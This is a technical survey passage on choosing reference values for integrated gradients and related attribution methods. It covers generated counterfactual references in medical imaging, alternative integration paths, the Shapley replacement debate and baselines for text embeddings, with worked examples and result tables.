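where *D* is the decoder and *C* the classifier under explanation. The loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the decoded image is healthy. The search stops at 99% confidence or after 50 steps, and the decoded image becomes the reference. The code has 512 numbers and the image 262,144 pixels, so the search cannot adjust each pixel separately. Geiger and colleagues left out a penalty for moving away from the input, because the search starts from a close reconstruction of it.

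A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it can generate an image by starting from noise and removing it gradually. To get a reference, Geiger and colleagues add noise to the diseased image but leave its coarse structure intact. The model then removes the noise under the label "healthy". At each step it estimates the noise with the label ($\epsilon_h$) and without it ($\epsilon_0$), and exaggerates the difference:

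$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + s\,(\epsilon_h - \epsilon_0).$$

With *s* = 7, the setting for X-rays and brain scans, the label has seven times its usual influence. The classifier plays no part in generating the reference, so its weaknesses cannot shape the result, but the procedure also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will classify the result as healthy. The model also makes faint changes all over the image, so the researchers blend weakly changed areas back towards the input.

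An infilling model replaces a missing region of an image with content that fits its surroundings. It supplies reference values for that region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

### Filling in a region

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, looked for the smallest part of a photograph that a classifier must see to keep its answer. Their method, FIDO, describes that part by a mask *z*, with 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a dropped one. The classifier receives

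$$z \odot x + (1 - z)\odot \hat x ,$$

where $\hat x$ holds the infilled values and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. FIDO learns a probability of keeping each pixel. It draws masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps anew each time, and favours masks that keep the confidence high with few pixels. The probabilities are the explanation. They do not add up to a change in output, as the scores of a path method do.

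Chang and colleagues also tried the reverse search, looking for the region whose deletion makes the confidence drop. This produced more stray marks. They suspect that this search is too easy, because raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes is enough to lower the confidence, as in an adversarial attack.

One study compared six ways of filling in missing image regions on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The strongest was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted pixels fails to match a box that people drew around the object. The concentration score is lower, and therefore better, when the box is small and the classifier still recognises its contents after cropping and enlarging.

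| Filling | Localisation error | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of neighbouring pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN ranked first on one measure and last on the other. Chang and colleagues reply that a classifier may need only a small part of the object, or something beside it, such as the net around a fish. Their reply seems fair, since a fixed box in the centre of every photograph had an error of 46.9%, lower than the error of five of the six fillings.

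Infilling can also mislead by highlighting a feature that the model ignores. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data and the model uses only the first. If the first is missing, a perfect infilling model restores it from the second and the output stays the same. Keeping either feature preserves the prediction, so the explanation may highlight the second.

Chang and colleagues acknowledged that the quality of the infilling model limits the quality of their explanations, and they expected better generative models to improve them. Later researchers used such models to alter whole images and combined the altered images with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

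### Why this class and not that one

When the reference comes from another class, as in IG², the scores explain why the model chose one class over the other. The reference can also come from a comparison group instead of being an altered copy of the input, as in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020), a study of RNA splicing. In splicing, a cell cuts pieces out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest. The study's network used 1,357 features to predict whether a given piece stays in.

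The researchers wanted to know what distinguishes pieces whose inclusion changes in part of the brain from pieces that every tissue keeps. They tried four selections from the second group as references: the members nearest its median, members close to the example being explained, random members, and the centres of clusters. They grouped related features into 781 sets, then used a statistical test to check whether a set's scores were larger for the brain-specific pieces than for a random mixture.

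With a straight path from zero, no set passed the test. With the decoded all-zero code, the researchers' reference for the average of the data, 73 sets passed, and with the median reference 621 did. Keeping the zero reference but using a path through neighbouring data points raised the number from none to 488. The researchers concede that finding more features is not necessarily better, and 70 to 100 sets were enough for the best predictions.

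Their other evidence is stronger. The features ranked highest with the median reference included more known regulators than the top features from Deep SHAP. The method also pointed to the protein A1CF as a regulator of splicing in the liver, and data from mice without the A1CF gene supported this. *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* later applied the method to tumour classifiers, with the median of normal tissue samples as the reference.

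In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) used a cycle-GAN to generate a counterfactual for each image, and kept it only if the classifier gave the new class a probability of at least 80%. A cycle-GAN is a pair of generators that learn from unpaired examples to translate images from one class to another and back.

Pixel rankings were tested by copying the highest-ranked pixels from the real image into the counterfactual and measuring how quickly the original prediction returned. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

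| Task | Ordinary integrated gradients | Counterfactual reference | Raw difference | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Odd or even number of triangles | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Fruit-fly synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Ordinary integrated gradients did no better than chance on the task where the evidence is a missing shape. But the test favours the counterfactual reference, because that reference ranks pixels that are the same in both images last, and copying those pixels changes nothing. On the first three tasks, ranking pixels by how much the generator had changed them worked equally well. The gradients helped only on the synapse task, in which the network had to sort electron microscope images by neurotransmitter, which human experts cannot do. The Funke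 Lab published a successor, QuAC, in December 2024 and reports that it revealed previously unknown visual differences between these synapses.

As with any reference, features that the counterfactual shares with the input get no credit. Suppose a model scores pneumonia as 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* is a shadow on the lung and *b* is a mark that a portable X-ray machine leaves on its images. A patient's image has both, so the input is (1, 1). If the generator removes only the shadow, the reference is (0, 1), and the attributions are 2 for the shadow and 0 for the mark. With the reference (0, 0), the mark gets 3, which is more than the shadow's 2.

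Whether the mark shows up therefore depends on the generator. A search guided by the classifier is likely to remove it, because removing it lowers the score for pneumonia. A diffusion model might remove it if the mark is more common among sick patients in its training data. Anyone checking for such shortcuts needs a second reference that lacks the mark.

The contrast with another class does not require a generator. *FRInGe* notes that its target prediction could favour a chosen alternative class instead of being spread evenly across classes.

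### When the disease is an absence

Geiger and colleagues argue that medical images need a stricter idea of missingness. One of their examples is manometry, which records the pressure along the oesophagus during a swallow. Some disorders show up as missing pressure, which is close to an all-zero reference, so attributions computed against that reference can miss the disease. A pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) can cause a similar problem because it can appear as a dark area on an X-ray.

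They require a reference to be neutral, plausible and close to the input. Their VAE search goes past neutral to 99% confidence in "healthy", which in a two-class model means log-odds of −4.6 for disease, where 0 would be neutral. The scores therefore account for the whole change from a confident healthy prediction to the actual one.

Their mathematical argument concerns references that are nearly right. Let *x*\* be the perfect counterfactual and *b* any other reference. Then

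$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}(x;x^*)\rVert \le \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert x-x^*\rVert + G\Big)\lVert b-x^*\rVert ,$$

where *L* limits how fast the gradient can change and *G* is the largest partial derivative along the paths. The term with *G* comes from the altered differences from reference, and the term with *L* from the altered slopes. A closer reference therefore has a smaller worst-case error.

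A reference closer to the perfect counterfactual can still have a larger actual error. Suppose the output is *F* = *a*, the input is (1, 1) and the perfect counterfactual is (0, 1). The reference (0, −99) is 100 units from the counterfactual but gives the right scores, 1 and 0, because the model ignores the second feature. The reference (0.5, 1) is half a unit away but halves the score of *a* to 0.5.

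### The medical comparison

Geiger and colleagues tested the references on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans with tumours, all with the diseased region marked. The ordinary references were zeros, ones, uniform noise, a blurred copy of the input (standard deviation 20 pixels) and 50 random training samples, whose scores were averaged using expected gradients. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside the marked region. Its last row uses the difference between the input and the VAE counterfactual as the explanation, without gradients.

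| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training samples | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 healthy samples | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Diffusion counterfactual | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| VAE counterfactual | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Raw difference, VAE | 87% | 97% | 89% |

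The best counterfactual reference beat the best ordinary one on all three datasets. The gain was largest for manometry, where the argument about absence applies most directly, and smallest for chest X-rays, where a blurred copy came within two percentage points. On manometry, a second measure of overlap, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.19 with zeros to 0.32 with the VAE. On chest X-rays, the all-ones reference tied for the best value, 0.15.

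Real healthy images from other people helped little as references, because their anatomy differs from the patient's everywhere and these differences also receive attribution. IG², whose search uses no generator, placed between 88% and 96% of its attribution outside the marked regions.

These results are less conclusive about the classifier. The measure scores agreement with medical experts, so a reference that differs from the input only inside the marked region would get a perfect 0% whatever the classifier relied on. This objection holds only in part, because the raw difference did much worse than integrated gradients with the same counterfactual, so the good results cannot come from the generator's edits alone.

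Even so, most of the attribution lies outside the marked regions with every reference, and some of that may be correct. Geiger and colleagues took the scores from the zero reference and removed those outside the marked region. If only that region mattered, the remaining scores should have done well in ablation tests, but they did not do so consistently. Either the classifier uses other parts of the image, or replacing pixels disturbs it in ways unrelated to their importance. The researchers could not tell which, and they set the ablation tests aside.

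### What generator errors do to the scores

In a linear model, the effect of an error is easy to calculate. If the generator returns $x^*_i + e_i$ instead of the correct value $x^*_i$, feature *i* gets the score

$$w_i(x_i - x^*_i) - w_i e_i .$$

Integrated gradients multiplies the error in each pixel by the model's coefficient, so errors in pixels that the model ignores don't affect the attribution. It can therefore do better than the raw difference, which counts all errors equally. But if the decoder blurs healthy tissue and the classifier responds to that tissue's texture, the tissue receives attribution for a change that only the decoder made.

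Some methods still use the generated change as the explanation. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) trains one generator to make a normal version of a medical image and another to make a change map that turns the normal version back into the original. The training objective has no term for a classifier's output, so the map can show how the two sets of images differ, but not which differences a particular classifier uses.

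Geiger and colleagues tested how realistic their counterfactuals were by measuring how far these images were from real healthy ones in the classifier's internal representation.

| Compared with real healthy images | Manometry | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other healthy images | 52 | 21 | 16 |
| VAE counterfactuals | 443 | 388 | 291 |
| Diffusion counterfactuals | 599 | 348 | 814 |
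| Diseased images | 1,038 | 414 | 1,240 |

All the counterfactuals are closer to healthy images than the diseased images are, but none comes close to matching real healthy images. The chest X-rays improved least, and the researchers say that the generators failed most noticeably there. The VAE's figures may also overstate its realism, because its search changes the image until the same classifier labels it healthy, and an adversarial change could reduce this distance too. The diffusion figures are safer evidence of realism because that method doesn't use the classifier.

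The generators' average change per pixel was 1.7 to 5.4 times as large inside the marked region as outside it. But the marked region may cover only a small part of the image, so weak changes elsewhere can add up to most of the total, as the raw differences show.

Two experiments tested the effect of errors in the counterfactual. In one, Geiger and colleagues implanted a tumour-shaped object in healthy brain scans and trained a new classifier to detect it, so the original scan was the perfect counterfactual. The attributions gradually worsened as they moved the reference from the original scan, through the generated counterfactuals, to all zeros. In the other, they added increasing noise to the generated counterfactuals for the three real datasets, and the attributions again gradually worsened. Small errors therefore seem to do limited damage, although random noise poorly imitates the errors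 of a generator that consistently removes the wrong structure.

Latent integrated gradients, an earlier method, replaces both the input and the reference with generated images, so any flaw the two images share cancels when the reference is subtracted from the input. But the method then explains a generated image rather than the patient's actual scan. When Geiger and colleagues adapted it to their VAE, it put 80%, 96% and 84% of the attribution outside the marked regions.

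### Several counterfactuals, and the cost

A diseased scan may have several plausible healthy versions, and each can produce different attribution scores. Geiger and colleagues therefore also averaged the scores over 50 counterfactuals for each image. They varied the counterfactuals by making small random changes to the optimised code for the VAE and by adding fresh noise during denoising for the diffusion model.

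Averaging made little difference. On manometry, the share of attribution outside the marked region rose from 72% to 74% for the VAE and fell from 75% to 74% for the diffusion model, and no figure on the other datasets changed by more than one point. The 50 VAE versions all come from codes near a single solution, so they provide little information about very different healthy versions. Averaging can reduce errors that vary between versions, but not errors common to all of them, such as a decoder's blur.

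Geiger and colleagues claim only that their counterfactuals are more informative than the usual references, not that they are the truth. They also point out that two quite different generators each improved the results, and that a better generator could replace either.

Training takes most of the computing time. On one GPU, the VAEs took 28 to 65 minutes to train and the diffusion models took 11 to 41 hours. After training, generating one counterfactual took less than 2.5 seconds on average, and generating 50 with the diffusion model took up to 32 seconds.

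Training can take too much computation when there are many classes. Eckstein and colleagues' method requires a cycle-GAN for every pair of classes, which would mean 499,500 of them for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Some pairs would not work, since a cycle-GAN is unlikely to turn a mouse into a tree. The method also gives no explanation for an image whose translation fails. Conclusions about a whole class can be biased if those images are discarded, or if the GAN reproduces only some of the variety in its training data.

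## Implausible inputs between the reference and the input

A generated counterfactual can serve as a realistic reference, but integrated gradients computes most of its gradients at points between the reference and the input. These points can be unlike any real data even when the reference and the input are both realistic.

If all the data lie on a circle, the midpoint of two opposite data points is the centre, where there are no data. Similarly, a half-and-half blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure rather than a real photograph. With a black reference, the halfway image is a dimmer version of the photograph, which a camera could have taken. Replacing black with a real photograph, as expected gradients does, therefore makes the reference more realistic but the midpoint less realistic. A counterfactual that removes only a small lesion makes the midpoint less implausible than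 a blend of two photographs, since the halfway image shows ordinary anatomy with a half-transparent lesion.

Methods that switch whole features from reference to input also create implausible inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi note that baseline Shapley with a black reference runs the model on images in which some pixels are black and the rest come from the photograph. They consider these images less realistic than dimmed photographs.

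### Why the gradients there may be arbitrary

Training fits a network's outputs to the training examples and constrains them only loosely elsewhere. Two models can therefore agree on all realistic inputs and still have different gradients in between. Let the data lie on the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 2$, and compare the models

$$A = x_1, \qquad B = x_1 + 1.5\,x_2\,(2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2).$$

The bracket is zero everywhere on the circle, so the models make the same prediction for every data point. From the reference (−1, −1) to the input (1, 1), the output rises by 2 in both models. Integrated gradients attributes this rise entirely to the first feature in model *A*, with scores of 2 and 0, and entirely to the second in model *B*, with scores of 0 and 2, even though no test on realistic data could tell the models apart.

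*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem in image networks. Along the straight line from a black image to a photograph, the gradient was about ten times as large as the slope of the output in the direction of the line. Most of the gradient therefore describes changes to the image that don't occur along the path. The contributions from this part of the gradient cancel when summed over all pixels, but they still leave scores on unrelated pixels.

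Implausible inputs cannot be the only cause of this noise. Miglani and colleagues found that the scores were noisier on the part of the line nearest the photograph, where the images are most realistic.

Several methods address this problem by changing the path. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, under minor technical conditions, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further axioms. One is that a feature's units do not affect its score. The other, proportionality, requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. A method that changes the path and gives different scores therefore violates at least one of these axioms.

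### Moving the least sensitive pixels first

Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path as it goes:

1. Start at the reference and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest partial derivatives, ignoring sign.
3. Move only these pixels towards their values in the input, and add gradient times change to their scores.
4. Repeat until the image matches the input.

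A pixel that equals its reference value never changes along the path, so its score is still zero. The order of the changes can also have a large effect on the scores. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), very small steps give the following scores.

| Reference | Integrated gradients | Guided Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 and 3 | 6 and 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 and 4.5 | 0 and 6 |

From (1, 0), the slope is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The method moves $x_1$ first, which doesn't change the output, so $x_2$ then gets all the credit. From (0, 0), both slopes start at zero, but $x_2$ has further to go and moves faster. The slope for $x_1$ becomes larger than the slope for $x_2$, so the method finishes moving $x_2$ before it returns to $x_1$.

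The method satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, and Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove that it satisfies a form of symmetry. They leave additivity, a part of linearity, for further study, but a small example shows that it fails. From the reference (1, 0), the function $5x_1$ gets the scores 5 and 0, and $x_1x_2$ gets 0 and 6. Under additivity their sum would get 5 and 6, but it gets 8 and 3 because adding $5x_1$ makes the method move $x_2$ first.

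Kapishnikov and colleagues recognise that a path far from the straight line may pass through inputs too unlike the data, so they offer a version in which the path must visit anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. Using a black reference, they measured how well the scores separated pixels inside regions that people had marked from pixels outside them. A value of 0.5 on this measure is no better than chance.

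| Images and network | Integrated gradients | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retinal scans, Inception | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

The free path did better on photographs but much worse on the 165 retinal scans, where the anchors were essential.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* later tested Guided Integrated Gradients on six networks and reported less favourable results. The method beat ordinary integrated gradients on the insertion test for only two of the networks, and its scores overlapped less with the marked objects for all six.

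The method avoids large gradients, but the images on its path can still be unrealistic. Partway along, some pixels have their full colour while others are still black, much as in baseline Shapley. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that such a path may enter regions that contain adversarial examples.

### References with similar outputs

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) keep the straight-line path but choose references that the network treats much like the input. They start from a piecewise linear function in which the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 3 when both features are at most 1, and 3 and 1 when both are above 1. With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 2.5 to $x_1$ and 3.5 to $x_2$ at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). Yang and colleagues call this misleading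 because $x_1$ has three times the coefficient of $x_2$ at both inputs.

One proposed requirement, called weak dependence, is that the scores depend on the input only through the coefficients that apply at that input. A reference on the same linear piece as the input brings the scores closer to meeting this requirement, but each score still includes the feature's difference from its reference value. For example, if two features have coefficients in a 3 to 1 ratio, their scores have the same ratio only if both features differ from their reference values by the same amount.

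The original scores are also defensible because they include the rise in output over the lower piece, which is part of the change from (0, 0). A saturated feature would get no credit if the reference were on the same piece as the input. Yang and colleagues expect a large enough sample of references to contain some that differ considerably from the input.

Local path integration finds its references in four steps:

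1. Run the network on all the training images and record the raw class scores.
2. Group the images into clusters with similar scores, nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
3. Split each cluster into smaller groups, and keep the image nearest the centre of each group as its representative.
4. Find the input's cluster and average over its representatives, giving more weight to those from larger groups.

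The averaging works as in expected gradients, with one random point on the line from each reference to the input. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using 20 gradients per explanation. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
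| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

The plain gradient did much better than Yang and colleagues' method on deletion for ResNet-34, although they say their method consistently outperforms the related ones. Their method's advantage over expected gradients is clearer on insertion.

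With the usual averaging, completeness holds relative to the mean output over the cluster. The cluster is broad for something called "local", since nine clusters for 1,000 classes cover about 111 classes each on average. The references are also close to the input only in the network's output. Two photographs with similar class scores can have completely different pixels, so blending them still produces a double exposure.

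### Following the data through a generator's code

Manifold Integrated Gradients tries to keep every point on the path realistic. It relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. Zaher and colleagues learn this surface with a variational autoencoder. They then look for the path through its codes *z* that changes the image from the decoder *g* as little as possible along the way. The length of a path is

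$$L = \int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d\,g(z(t))}{dt} \right\rVert dt .$$

The shortest such path is called a geodesic. For data on a circle, it is an arc around the edge instead of a line through the centre. The method represents the path as a series of codes and adjusts the codes to shorten the path. It then decodes each code and, over all the steps, adds up the gradient times the change in the decoded image.

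Completeness, dummy and implementation invariance hold, as for any path method. Linearity holds too, because the path does not depend on the classifier. Symmetry can fail, since the decoder may brighten one pixel before another even if the classifier treats them identically.

Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers, measuring infidelity and sensitivity, which are both better when lower. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when the image changes. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation after a small change to the image.

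| Method | Infidelity, pets | Infidelity, flowers | Sensitivity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 7.65 | 15.26 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 6.41 | 12.19 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies | 4.30 | 9.81 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 1.86 | 3.46 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

They also altered images so that integrated gradients produced a misleading explanation. For VGG-16 on pet images, the similarity between the explanations before and after the attack was 0.87 for their method and 0.43 for integrated gradients. But the attack targeted the straight path, and they acknowledge that new attacks could target their own path.

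The gains are large, but the set-up favours the method. Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs, so the classifiers learned from the same kind of image that the path contains. It is unclear how well the method would explain an ordinary classifier. The path would also end at the reconstruction rather than the original photograph, so the scores would add up to the wrong output unless the reconstruction were perfect.

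Zaher and colleagues also used unrealistic references, plain black and plain white images, for a fair comparison with integrated gradients. They had to add these images to the autoencoder's training data so that it could reproduce them. Their numerical comparison leaves out a simpler path, a straight line between the autoencoder's codes for the reference and the input. In one of their examples, that line gave a similar explanation, so the benefit of finding the shortest path is uncertain.

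Even a perfect model of the data may not determine the path. If the data lie on a circle, two equally short arcs connect any two opposite points. For the output $x_1x_2$, with (−1, −1) as the reference and (1, 1) as the input, the arc through the lower right gives attributions of −3.14 to $x_1$ and 3.14 to $x_2$. The arc through the upper left reverses the signs, and the straight line gives 0 to both.

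### Measuring distance by the model's output

Geodesic Integrated Gradients also looks for a shortest path, but it measures length by how much the model's output changes. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, want the path to avoid steep regions as far as possible. For a single output, the length is

$$L = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{d\,F(\gamma(t))}{dt} \right| dt .$$

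For inputs with few features, the method samples points, connects each to its nearest neighbours and finds the lowest-weight path through the resulting graph. For images, where sampling would need too many points, it starts with a continuous path and adjusts it to avoid large gradients.

Salek and Enguehard illustrate the benefit with two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents. Their network's output is almost flat except at the boundary between the classes. Integrated gradients gives some points on the same flat stretch very different scores, because the lines to those points run through the steep region for longer. The geodesic method gives points on the same stretch nearly equal scores. It also gives credit to black jets in a photograph despite a black reference, because its path can brighten a black pixel and darken it again. On the Pascal VOC photographs, Salek and Enguehard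 report better results than the other methods on both of their measures.

They also propose a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')| ,$$

where $A_i$ is the score of feature *i*. It rules out large positive and negative scores that offset each other. They say that a path method satisfies it exactly when the path is a geodesic, but this cannot be true in general. For $F = a - b$, with the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), every path gives *a* a score of 3 and *b* a score of −1. The absolute scores add up to 4, while the output changes by only 2. The negative score is also correct, since *b* did lower the output.

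The shortest path is not unique either, because every path on which the output never falls has the same minimum length, equal to the total rise in output. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge this problem for flat regions, where movement adds no length, but it also arises elsewhere. The result therefore depends partly on how the search chooses among equally short paths. Because the path depends on the model, linearity can fail, as it does for Guided Integrated Gradients. Nothing in the definition of length keeps the path close to the data.

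### Reweighting the gradients

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, from 2026, normally keeps the straight path and tries to limit the damage that erratic gradients do. At each step, it takes the change in output δ*F* and divides it among the features with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)} ,$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative for feature *i*. The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit, and the paper recommends τ = 3. A feature's score is the sum of $w_i\,\delta F$ over all the steps. The weights add up to 1, so completeness holds.

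Because the formula leaves out the difference between the input and the reference, a black pixel can receive credit even with a black reference. But the weights are never zero, so the method violates the dummy axiom. For a model with two features whose output is $x_1$, the gradient is (1, 0), yet with τ = 3 the unused feature still gets 42% of the credit. Doubling the output lowers the unused feature's share to 21%, so the method also violates linearity.

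The new method can also change the signs of attributions, because at each step it gives every feature the same sign as the change in the output. For the output 2*a* − *b* at (3, 1), with the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 6 and −1, while the new method gives 3.66 and 1.34. In the paper's tests on ResNet101, a variant that restores the sign of each gradient raised the overlap with marked objects from 0.16 to 0.25 but lowered the insertion score from 0.49 to 0.31.

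On ImageNet, the original version did about as well as the best rival at ranking pixels, with an average lead of 0.44%. Its advantage in stability was much larger, averaging about 55 times across three measures. Only one of these measures adjusts for the size of the scores, and on that one the advantage over the next-best method was 1.4 to 12.7 times. Nearly equal weights for all features would also be very stable, even if they revealed little about the model. The paper cautions that stability and low noise do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

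### Two identical features

The Shapley value literature has a parallel dispute over how to replace missing features. Suppose again that two features always have the same value, here 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a model reads only the first. Independent replacement ignores the features that are present when it draws a value for the missing one, so it can produce inputs that never occur, such as (0, 1). Conditional replacement draws only values consistent with the features present, so the value of either feature determines the replacement for the other.

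The output is 1 for the input (1, 1) and averages 0.5 over the data, so the difference to divide between the two features is 0.5. The four models below make identical predictions on all the data.

| Model | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
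| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Independent replacement identifies which feature each model uses. But in the last row, its large scores come from behaviour that no real input would trigger. Conditional replacement depends only on the model's predictions for real data, so it cannot distinguish the four models.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional replacement gives credit to features that the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, but the other seven also received nonzero scores. In a fairness audit, an auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a forbidden feature.

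They also point out that if every value in the input is unique in the dataset, a single feature is enough to identify the record, and all the features get equal credit whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended independent replacement on causal grounds in 2020. The model's inputs cause its output, and removing one is an intervention on that input. Changing $x_1$ in the model's input does not change $x_2$, however strongly the two are associated in real data. On this view, conditional replacement conflates a feature's effect on the output with the information it carries about the other features.

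Frye and colleagues took the opposite view in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, also from 2020. They argued that explanations based on impossible inputs can be wrong about how the model behaves in use and can hide its dependence on a sensitive attribute. If $x_2$ is a person's sex and $x_1$ is a perfect proxy for it, a model that uses only $x_1$ still treats men and women differently, but independent replacement gives sex a score of zero.

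Both sides appeal to fairness but are asking different questions. An auditor should use independent replacement to find out whether the model uses a forbidden feature, and conditional replacement or a direct comparison of the groups to find out whether its decisions correlate with that feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), preferring independent replacement for explaining credit decisions and conditional replacement for discovering biological relationships. The two methods agree if the features are independent, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove.

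### What a path along the data leaves unresolved

A learned reference can remove the implausible starting point, and if it is close to the input, it also limits how strange the blends can be, but it does not remove them. A learned path can replace the blends with realistic inputs, insofar as the generator is accurate, but the gradients on that path still contain information about unrealistic inputs.

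The two models on the circle show why. With the reference (−1, −1) and the input (1, 1), either arc gives model *A* the scores 2 and 0, as the straight line does. Model *B* gets 4 and −2. The models agree at every point on the arc, but their scores differ because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed. On a circle, changing one feature alone generally moves the point away from the data.

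One could keep only the part of the gradient that points along the circle. Both models would then get attributions of 1.67 and 0.33, even though model *A* does not use $x_2$. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related method, tangentially aligned integrated gradients, which chooses the reference so that the explanation points along the surface of the data.

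The same choice arises with the duplicate features. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) contains only inputs whose two features are equal, so it preserves the relationship between them. If the model depends only on $x_1$, the full gradient gives that feature all the credit, as independent replacement does, while the gradient's component along the line gives each feature half, as conditional replacement does. A realistic path therefore does not settle whether to credit a feature only if the model uses it, or also if it carries information about a feature the model uses.

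## Reference values for text and transformer models

A scan with a half-transparent lesion is odd but still an image, whereas text has no equivalent because no word is halfway between "good" and "bad". A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Attribution methods work on these numbers because gradients need inputs that can change by tiny amounts. A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding.

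Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "good" at (2, 2) and "bad" at (−2, 2). The point halfway between them is (0, 2), where there may be no word. Integrated gradients still computes a gradient there. It also moves every token at once, so midway along the path the model's input is a sequence of vectors that match no words.

In this example, the output is the first number plus half the second, so the output for "good" is 3. A third word, "fine", is at (1, 2). The score of "good" depends on the reference as follows.

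| Reference | Vector | Output at reference | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| "bad" | (−2, 2) | −1 | 4 |
| "fine" | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the three words | (0.33, 2) | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Using the average embedding as the reference compares a word with the centre of the vocabulary. The average may not match any real word, and it changes if common words are given more weight. Substituting a word lets us ask a clear question, such as why the model gave this output for "good" instead of the one it gives for "bad". The input and the reference are then both real sentences, but they must have the same number of tokens, and the words they share get zero attribution.

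### The zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero vector as the reference value for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a word with no importance would have a zero embedding. They admitted that a zero vector is not a valid input to a text network, unlike a black image for an image network.

The scores in their examples looked sensible. A network that classified questions by answer type relied on "how many" to identify questions with numeric answers, and the scores also showed that it wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. For a translation network, they used a reference with every embedding set to zero except those for the start and end markers of the sentence, and the German "morgen" got most of its score from "morning".

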